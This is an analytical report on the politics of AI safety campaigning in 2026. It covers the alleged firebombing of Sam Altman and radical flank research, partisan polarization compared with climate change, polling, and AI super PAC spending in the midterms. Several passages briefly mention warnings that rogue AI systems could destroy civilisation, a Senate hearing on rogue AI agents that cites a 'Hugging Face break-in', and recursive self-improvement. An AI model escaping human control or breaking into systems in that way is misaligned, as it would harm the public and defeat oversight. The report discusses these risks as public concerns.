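Some defenders think organised protest prevents violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, points out that the Luddites, early 19th-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines. He advises governments and companies to engage with groups that want regulation or a pause, and thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups.

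Transformer adds the example of the climate movement, which told the public for decades that the stakes were existential without causing a matching rise in violence against oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because climate change is gradual and thousands of companies and billions of consumers contribute to it, so a would-be attacker has no obvious person to stop. Warnings about AI describe a sudden disaster that may be only a few years away and that a handful of companies would cause.

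Moreno-Gama's history does not clearly support either side. He had access to two groups that offered lawful or nonviolent activities, and he allegedly chose violence. Goldman reports Elmore's remark that Moreno-Gama never got further with PauseAI than its public server, so he may have met people there who shared his fears without doing the organising that is supposed to restrain people. Nobody can count how many people in his position PauseAI has calmed down.

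The co-founder's case counts more strongly against the idea that organising restrains people, because he was an experienced organiser. But his colleagues heard him renounce nonviolence and warned the police, which they could not have done if he had been alone at home.

### Experiments on radical tactics

Extreme activists can also affect more moderate groups that share their cause. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radicals may help everyone who works on an issue by drawing attention to it, or may leave the whole movement "tarnished", particularly if they are violent.

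Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants in each experiment read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence.

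Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics. The researchers' explanation is that a group that holds legal protests looks less radical beside people who destroy property, so participants identified with it and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect. This result counts somewhat against Elmore's hope that a demand for a pause would make licensing look moderate, although the experiments measured support for groups rather than for policies.

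An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), appears to show the opposite. It reported six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, in which protesters did things like block a highway or vandalise property. Extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and identified less with the protesters, largely regardless of their own politics.

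The two papers are compatible because participants in the 2020 paper judged the movement that had carried out the extreme protest, while those in the 2022 paper judged a separate group that had not. Radicals can lower support for themselves and raise it for moderates, as long as the audience knows that the two groups are separate.

Weaker evidence from a real campaign supports the same conclusion. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older environmental group with conventional methods, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, a net gain of about 37 people in the sample. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also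 tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

The survey had no control group, and a United Nations climate conference opened in Egypt the day before the motorway protests began. People who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change, so the link between the two changes may not be causal. The result still makes it unlikely that the protests badly damaged Friends of the Earth.

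Social Change Lab, where Rogers works, gives a similar account of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its methods, and the group itself said its direct action had failed. The lab credits the protests with making insulation a prominent issue, after which moderate groups won changes in policy. But energy prices in Britain were rising steeply at the time, which would have made insulation more popular anyway.

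### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

The help that radicals give to moderates depends on a clear separation between them, which the 2022 experiments created by describing two distinct groups to every participant. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for half a century before Just Stop Oil existed, but most people have never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. After the attack on Altman, Goldman had to write a long article explaining the difference between two groups "with similar names".

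PauseAI and Stop AI are separate in important ways. Stop AI's founders started it because PauseAI would not let them break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US has not worked with Stop AI since. But in February 2024, before Stop AI existed, PauseAI US organised a legal protest outside OpenAI with the man whose alleged threat later caused the lockdown. An opponent who wants to link the two groups can accurately cite that protest.

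The protesters also have ties to more conventional organisations. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. In March 2026 Elmore and Nate Soares of MIRI both spoke at a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race, in which Stop AI also took part. The protest's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had been on a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind and had held a Frame Fellowship, the programme for online creators. These ties don't connect any of these people with violence, but they do mean that a member of the public who tries to distinguish research institutes, lawful protesters and people who chain themselves to doors will find the same names in more than one group.

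Opponents have good reason to erase the boundary between moderates and radicals. Krishnan's word "doomers" implied that the two were the same, which nobody told participants in the experiments. News coverage can also erase the boundary, even without a political motive. The headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer".

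If the public sees only one movement, the 2020 experiments are the better guide, and extreme acts will lower support for the whole cause. Those experiments studied protests, and someone accused of attempted murder would presumably repel people more than a blocked road. Elmore still expects the problem to shrink as the public learns more about AI, which is plausible, since few people confuse Friends of the Earth with Just Stop Oil. Until then, moderates in AI safety have less to gain from radicals than moderates in the climate movement do. They also cannot arrange the benefit themselves, because coordinating with radicals would destroy the separation that produces it.

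### After the attack

Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people about AI safety groups before and after the attack on 10 April 2026. The Just Stop Oil study was possible because the researchers expected a protest. Nobody could have planned a survey around this attack, but any organisation that happened to be polling on AI in early April could repeat its questions.

AI safety groups condemned the attack at once, but Transformer found many people outside the field celebrating it on Reddit and Instagram, some under their full names. These comments suggest that some people were hostile enough to AI executives to excuse violence. They are weak evidence of average opinion, because people who joke about a firebombing online are not a random sample, and someone who enjoys an attack on a billionaire may have no interest in AI safety laws. Participants in the Engagious focus groups still supported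 safety measures in July, so the attack had evidently not made such measures unpopular. Without a comparable test from before April, it is impossible to tell whether support had fallen.

There is even less evidence about whether the attack affected funding. No major donor appears to have announced that it was leaving the field because of the attack, and five days afterwards Goldman still described the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's main funder. If a donor quietly declined to renew a grant, though, there would be no public record. Goldman did find that the attack had hurt morale, because some members of Stop AI had become anxious about being associated with it.

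Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack took place, and she answered journalists' questions about it instead of talking about her proposals. By September lawmakers were eager to meet Soares, who had taken part in the same protest as Stop AI six months earlier, so his association with protesters had clearly not made him unwelcome. But the Hugging Face break-in in July could have hidden a real loss of access to lawmakers in the spring.

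Krishnan's accusation is the clearest political consequence of the attack on record, and it came from an administration whose officials had been criticizing "doomers" since 2025. The attack gave people who already distrusted the field a more serious charge to make against it. It is still unknown whether it changed the minds of people who were undecided. Researchers could test this with a fairly cheap survey experiment, in which a random half of the participants read a news report about the attack and everyone then rates their trust in PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety and a university laboratory that studies the same risks. If trust fell only for PauseAI, the public can tell the groups apart better than Leicht fears.

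## Party division over AI in autumn 2026, compared with climate change

Until 2026 Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed about AI. A poll reported by TIME found that 75% of each party's supporters preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. In February 2026 RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* said that AI had not yet become a partisan issue.

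Some critics of public campaigning fear that publicity will destroy this agreement. Merve Hickok complained that rival donors had polarised policymakers, but voters could become polarised too. While an issue gets little attention, people in both parties can share a vague worry about it. Once it is in the news every day, politicians have to take positions, and voters learn which position their party holds. A Republican who used to feel uneasy about AI may stop worrying because Democrats have taken up the issue.

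A campaign that raises average concern could still make a law less likely if it divides the parties. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, and the president can veto them, so a bill that only one party supports rarely becomes federal law.

### How Americans divided over climate change

In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008, the share of Democrats who said so was more than 30 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans. The scientific evidence had grown stronger in the meantime, so if voters had simply been learning from scientists, both parties should have moved in the same direction.

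*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) attributes the polarization to political leaders. Few voters can judge climate science for themselves, so they save effort by following signals from the party and media they prefer, often without checking their accuracy. Political scientists call these signals elite cues. Public opinion about AI seems just as susceptible to them, since hardly anyone can check a claim about whether future systems will obey their developers.

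In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republican voters mainly reacted against Democratic leaders on climate change rather than following Republican ones. The two political scientists combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one starting in 1986. They then used a computer to analyse news coverage from the same years and track the cues each party's leaders were giving. Scepticism, including among Republican voters, rose and fell with these cues, especially those from Democrats.

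The order of events supports their interpretation. According to Big Think, Democratic statements in favour of climate science increased first and Republican scepticism rose afterwards, while changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues. This makes it unlikely that Democratic politicians were only responding to the polls, but both changes could still have had a common cause. A proposed climate law, for example, could have led Democrats to speak up and made Republicans suspicious of the science that justified it.

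Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Participants read a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the cues made some of them more sceptical. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, so they were not typical of the country.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that American conservatives' doubts about climate change depend on how much political news they take in, while their doubts about evolution do not. Tesler also compared different periods and countries and ran an experiment, and in each case opinion on global warming followed cues from politicians. People can evidently reject a scientific finding without such cues, as some do with evolution, but the cues made a large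 difference to opinion on climate change.

A rival explanation is that fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks created the doubt. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, responds that even conservative news outlets' coverage was more mixed than this account suggests, and that Republicans mostly heard about the danger from politicians they already opposed. If industry propaganda turned Republicans against climate science, AI safety groups should worry most about AI companies' advertising. If Democratic politicians' support for the science turned them against it, the groups should also worry about allies such as Bernie Sanders.

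Democrats can also react against Republican leaders. Big Think mentions earlier research that found this effect before the Iraq War, when Democratic leaders were sending mixed messages. Democrats might therefore grow more afraid of AI because Donald Trump favours it, even if they have heard no warnings from AI safety groups.

### Climate policy went ahead anyway

Defenders of campaigning can reply that governments adopted many climate policies while Americans were quarrelling over climate change. The European Union began trading emission permits in 2005. The British Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of votes against, and nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. Even in the United States, Congress approved large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 without any Republican votes.

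The American example also shows the drawback of winning that way. Republicans cut back many of those subsidies in 2025, as soon as they controlled Congress and the presidency again. A company deciding whether to build a factory can wait to see who wins the next election, and so can an AI company deciding whether to obey a new safety regulator.

The foreign examples are less reassuring for AI than for climate change. Germany can reduce its own emissions whatever Washington does, and each tonne cut helps a little, but a German ban on superintelligence would not stop a company in California from building it. If the campaigners are right, one company is enough to cause the disaster they fear. Other countries could still press the United States to join an agreement, or restrict what American companies sell to them, but that is a slow route for people who expect AGI within a few years.

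### Coxon's resignation and the surge of alarm

On 8 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, that rogue AI systems could destroy civilisation. He appeared on CNN the same day. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views, according to a later Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. The campaigners' sponsored SciShow episode had drawn fewer than two million views.

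Concern spread well beyond the technology industry that week. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, was watching his daughter play field hockey when two parents asked him, "What is going on?" A minister in Miami had to answer questions about AI at Bible study. Palisade Research, which Jeffrey Ladish runs, is funded mainly by grants, but it received several individual donations within two days, including one for $40,000.

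Journalists who look for signs of panic will usually find some. The same report mentions an evening event in the Bay Area where none of the dozen or so chief executives present took the threat to humanity seriously. The report also includes a count, which is harder to dismiss: page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold and set a record. But page views measure curiosity, and some of those readers must have remained unconvinced.

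Nate Soares sold more copies of his book that Wednesday than he usually did in a week. He had been warning about extinction for years, but he told the Journal that "the message never broke containment until now". The filmmaker Daniel Roher also admitted that he had expected his March documentary about AI risk to have more impact. Both men had reason to exaggerate the impact of their earlier work, so their admissions are fairly credible.

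On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed slowing AI development first by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then by coordinating across the industry, and eventually by cooperating internationally, including with China. Sam Altman said he agreed. The heads of two leading companies had now accepted that development could be too fast, though neither called for the halt that MIRI and PauseAI want.

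thezvi reports that lawmakers, especially Democrats, had become much more willing to meet people who work on AI risk. The Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents gives a better idea of how the parties compared. Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican from Missouri, presented a slide about the Hugging Face break-in. An observer called the hearing "extremely bipartisan" and reported that every senator there wanted stricter liability for AI developers and new legislation soon. One senator asked whether Congress should ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

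The observer was sympathetic to the cause, and senators who attend such a hearing are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. Several also feared falling behind China. But none seems to have dismissed the danger as something the other party had made up.

### The response from Trump and his allies

President Trump was less receptive. By 14 September he had rejected calls for guardrails on AI and declared that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. According to The Dossier, a newsletter bitterly opposed to AI safety groups, Vice President Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competitors. The newsletter also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed effective altruism, and that Jensen Huang of the chip maker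 Nvidia called the warnings "made up".

Other allies of the administration suspected that AI safety nonprofits had helped plan Coxon's exit and then amplified it. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. He added that such a huge response "is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture".

The Dossier concludes that the campaign "has backfired" and has produced "robust organized opposition". But most of these opponents were active long before September. Vance had attacked AI safety concerns in his Paris speech more than a year and a half earlier. The Dossier's own list of opponents includes Microsoft, Meta and IBM, which had asked Congress in earlier months not to restrict open AI models. September differed in that many of these opponents spoke at once, about the same proposal, while the public was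 listening, which is how voters come to notice a cue.

Republicans could agree with most of what they said and still think AI might kill everyone. Trump's main argument is that an American slowdown would give China an advantage, and Vance's is that large companies want to write the rules for their own benefit. Vance himself had recently described chatbots' tendency to agree with their users as "kind of satanic". Huang's dismissal is closer to the denial that became common on climate change.

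The Dossier describes a possible international agreement on AI as "a Paris Climate Deal 2.0 with China", and one of its readers listed warnings about AI alongside the "climate change hoax". If Republicans come to think of AI safety in this way, they can reject it without hearing any argument about AI.

### What the autumn polls found

Four polls put the share of Americans with some serious worry about AI at a little over 60%.

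- Politico found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
- David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom thezvi quotes, found that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.
- In a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly, as reported by Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.
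- Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of voters feared a loss of control over AI, about the same as in August 2025.

The Reuters/Ipsos result is the most surprising, because it suggests that a year that included a bestselling book, a major break-in and Coxon's resignation barely changed how many people had this fear. AI's importance to voters changed far more. Shor found that it had risen as much in the week after the resignation as in the whole previous year. AI now ranked 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime, up from 29th in Blue Rose Research's January ranking. The surge apparently drew attention to a fear that many people already had but, as Jain's June poll had shown, few acted on.

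The gap between the parties varied with the question pollsters asked. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how many people considered the risks of AI very serious. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey, 1,007 likely voters said whether they put safety or innovation first and what they thought of the president's AI policy. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey about data centres. The table shows these results alongside AP-NORC's.

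| View | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is developing too quickly | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Opposed to data centres in their own community | August | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 15–16 September | 86% | 18% | 68 |

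AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and the two parties hardly differed. Democrats gave more weight to the environment, while Republicans gave more to economic growth and competition with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

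The parties thus agreed most about control of AI, the subject that AI safety groups care about most, and disagreed most on issues such as data centres, where AI overlaps with an older dispute. Environmental damage was the reason opponents of data centres gave most often, named by 28% of respondents, so some of the division over data centres was probably the division over climate change. A campaign that recruits people through their objections to data centres may bring that division into the campaign.

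China could divide the parties over control as well. In Politico's poll, respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Shor still found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after reminding respondents of the risk from China. The two results are consistent if people want the government to do something about AI but don't want to lose the American lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted AI development to slow down and that most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, so a politician can truthfully claim public support for either position.

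CBS News interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and concluded that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Whether people expected AI to take jobs mattered more than either, and those who did were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 24-point difference between the parties that YouGov found days later. One possible reason is that YouGov's figure counts only people who chose the strongest answer, "very serious". If many Republicans thought the risks were somewhat serious, the two parties could be closer than that figure suggests.

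Voters had not decided which party to trust on AI either. On 15 September, Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better, a low share for an issue that is supposed to have become a matter of party loyalty.

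Republicans had not fully taken up the president's position either. Of the Republicans surveyed in *Trump and AI*, 77% approved of his overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and another 42% weren't sure. They may have disagreed with him, or they may not have known his policy, which they would learn if it got more publicity.

### When the gap opened

No pollster seems to have published results for the same question from just before and just after the events of September, so it is unclear whether those events drove the parties apart. AP-NORC's 22-point gap on the speed of AI is ten points wider than the gap in YouGov's poll of 25–27 July 2026, in which 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. But the two organisations recruit respondents differently and word the question differently, which may explain the whole difference.

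YouGov (2026) had asked apparently the same question between 29 May and 1 June, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. The gap grew from 5 points in that poll to 12 in the July poll two months later. The July poll covered 1,559 people, about 500 from each party. If the earlier poll had a similar sample, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 11 points, so a change of 7 could easily be due to chance. The gap had also been 9 points in YouGov's poll of 9–11 May 2026, which used slightly different wording.

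Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) has the best series, which covers a longer period and gives the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
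|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

In 2023, concern about AI was 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 it was 7 points higher among Democrats, a shift of 20 points. Pew carried out the 2026 survey in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and three months before Coxon resigned, so neither event can have caused the change.

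Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and the open letters made AI a national subject, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. This is some evidence against the view that publicity divides people. The parties began to swap positions only later, and the biggest single shift, of ten points, came between 2024 and 2025, when Trump returned to the White House and adopted the technology industry's position on regulation.

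The change was concentrated among the most ideological voters. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Elite cues would produce this pattern if committed partisans follow their leaders most closely, as they usually do.

Pew's question is about daily life, however, and someone can dislike AI in schools and call centres without fearing extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is closer to the campaigners' message. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might cause the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. That gap also moved by 20 points, nearly all of it because concern rose among liberals.

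Republicans became much more sceptical about climate change, whereas conservatives' fear of extinction from AI did not change while liberals' fear grew. Campaigners may have persuaded liberals and failed to persuade conservatives, but there is no sign on this question that they put anyone off. In Pew's series, however, Republicans' concern had fallen ten points since 2023, to 49%, which was still higher than in 2021.

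### Campaigners, incidents, insiders and the president

Years of campaigning by AI safety groups do not explain the party gap well. The groups were active in 2023, when concern rose equally in both parties, and in the following years they talked mainly about loss of control and extinction. Yet Democrats also changed their minds about jobs, so whatever moved them affected their opinion of AI in general. Pew found that the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 68%.

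Distrust of the Trump administration would explain that better. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The change of president could have caused this reversal, whereas nothing about the technology could have. Some Democrats probably also grew more worried because they saw Trump and the heads of AI companies as allies.

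The July break-in had little effect on the public at first. In YouGov's poll later that month, fewer Democrats and Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly than in early June, though more independents did. Most members of the Engagious focus groups in August had never heard of the incident. It mattered more in Washington, where senators could cite it in detail, and it made Coxon's later warning easier to believe.

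The surge in attention followed the insiders' warnings within days, and the jump in Shor's ranking and the record number of Wikipedia readers are hard to attribute to anything else. Campaigners could not have produced that effect themselves, because Coxon was newsworthy partly for having worked at Anthropic and given up his job. But the insiders' warnings were connected to the campaign. Coxon repeated an argument that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made for years, although few people had asked for it until September. Reporters and legislators who then wanted to know more could turn at once to Soares and Palisade Research.

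Soares's remark supports the critics who say that campaigns about extinction achieved little by themselves. It also weakens the charge that these campaigns polarised the country, because a message that had not broken through to the public by September 2026 can hardly have divided the public by June.

It is too early to judge the effect of Trump's intervention. Two weeks after he spoke against guardrails, 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly. But Americans took about a decade to split along party lines over global warming, so this poll is weak evidence of what Republicans will think in 2028. Republican politicians were also sending mixed signals. Talking Points Memo reports that many Republican candidates distanced themselves from the president's support for unrestricted construction of data centres as the midterm elections approached.

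### After the election

Pollsters have so far published little evidence on whether the gap widened in November and December. Sacred Heart University surveyed voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey after the election about misleading political content made with AI. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that more than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned. The three states all lean Democratic, and a fake campaign video is a much smaller problem than an AI system that nobody can control. Even so, this result would be unlikely if Republicans had come to see any worry about AI as a Democratic attitude.

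Democratic politicians may yet give them that impression. After the party won control of Congress, some of its strategists met in Denver and discussed how to use AI against Trump. Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of* (2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, an organisation, will spend an initial $1.1 million researching how to talk to voters about AI. Rob Flaherty, one of its founders, said that voters had not known whom to trust at the start of the campaign and that Democrats now had the lead. Shor told the meeting that "we're watching the birth of a new political issue", and called it a rare one on which voters of both parties want regulation.

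Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that this agreement may not survive the way Democrats plan to use it. If Democratic leaders keep telling voters that regulating AI is what separates them from Trump, Republicans will turn against regulation, as they did with climate change. AI safety groups can't tell a party to stop agreeing with them, but they can make sure that Republicans also hear the case for regulation from people like Hawley. Florida governor Ron DeSantis may help without being asked, since he has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry and is widely expected to run for president again.

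Republican support is useful even to campaigners who don't mind a party fight. Trump can veto any AI bill until January 2029, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Democrats do not have that many seats, so a ban on superintelligence that only Democrats want would have to wait for another president.

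## AI campaign spending in the 2026 US midterm elections

Critics of public campaigning also fear that if it succeeds, richer opponents will mobilise against it. The November 2026 elections were the first large test of this objection, because two rival networks of super PACs each tried to elect a Congress that shared its views on AI.

### Two rival networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in funding. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that by April 2026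 the group claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group. KERA News (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

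Leading the Future seems to have entered politics in response to state AI regulation, not public alarm about extinction. When it appeared, New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act and the Senate had just voted down the moratorium on state AI laws. The group demanded national rules that would override state ones. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book a month later, and Coxon resigned a year later.

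Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes Leading the Future as a copy of the cryptocurrency industry's successful 2024 campaign. The main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Crypto companies raised more than Leading the Future did, even though nobody was warning voters that Bitcoin might cause human extinction. AI companies would therefore probably have resisted costly state laws whatever arguments had led to them.

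The objection also implies that the industry's spending should rise with public concern. That seemed likely in July 2026, when Leading the Future was keeping $31 million in reserve and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the biggest spending might still be ahead. After the alarm of September, however, the network spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge (2026) calculated in late October, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

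Leading the Future has another explanation. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, it thinks money achieves more in primaries, where it can make a candidate better known and influence their approach to AI. Both explanations may be right, but neither supports the idea that public alarm made the industry spend more.

Super PACs accounted for only part of the AI industry's political spending. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that by August, AI companies, mostly Meta and Google, had put more than $20 million into state races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* put Andreessen's and Horowitz's total contributions at $116 million, most of it for Republicans. These investors have interests besides AI, so the $116 million does not measure opposition to AI safety.

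### Why the win rates mislead

NDTV Profit published these figures for the two networks shortly after the election:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates it supported | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point, including one in Mississippi, where Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later conceded, according to *The Latest*, a running news report on the aftermath. Spending totals are also uncertain. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, perhaps because the networks' own figures include state races or other activities.

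On these numbers, Public First spent more and won less often. But a network can have a high win rate without influencing any election if it supports candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose a network supports 48 candidates, of whom 40 have a 98% chance of winning and eight have an even chance, and its money has no effect. It can expect about 43 winners (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5), a win rate of 90%, which is slightly higher than Leading the Future's.

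Fairshake claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

White also examined the competitive general-election races, which she defines in *Election results* as those that forecasters rated a toss-up or leaning towards one party. She reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that news organisations had called twelve of these races by the morning after the election, and that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of them. The defeat for the technology industry is less clear than this count suggests, because most of the money on the losing side was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio, and all nine losing candidates were Republicans in a year when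 Democrats won both houses of Congress.

A candidate's party predicted the result better than the network behind the candidate. Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, lost in November after Public First had spent $960,000 to help him in his primary. Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina and Aaron Flint of Montana, Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported, also lost. The winners Public First had supported included two Democrats who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047. Rutinel defeated a sitting Republican, so he probably benefited from the national swing as well as from Public First's money. None of these results shows that voters preferred one network's view of AI.

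### Alex Bores in New York

The networks opposed each other most directly in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, a State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

Bores had nearly twice as much outside AI money for him as against him, so he did not lose because a richer network overwhelmed him. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that the industry punished a legislator for regulating it, as Fairshake had punished critics of crypto in 2024. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted strict rules could choose either man. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who took this silence as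 a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it".

Leading the Future's spending against Bores may have helped the cause it was meant to weaken. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores lost and so had a motive to say this, but the spending did provoke a backlash. The race mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

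Leading the Future could still have gained from the race if it frightened other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which tracks the industry's political spending, thinks the network wanted to "intimidate" politicians into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Nobody can count the bills that legislators didn't introduce out of fear, but some legislators evidently weren't intimidated. Doug Fiefia, for example, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the super PACs' money in his campaign and won a seat in the state Senate.

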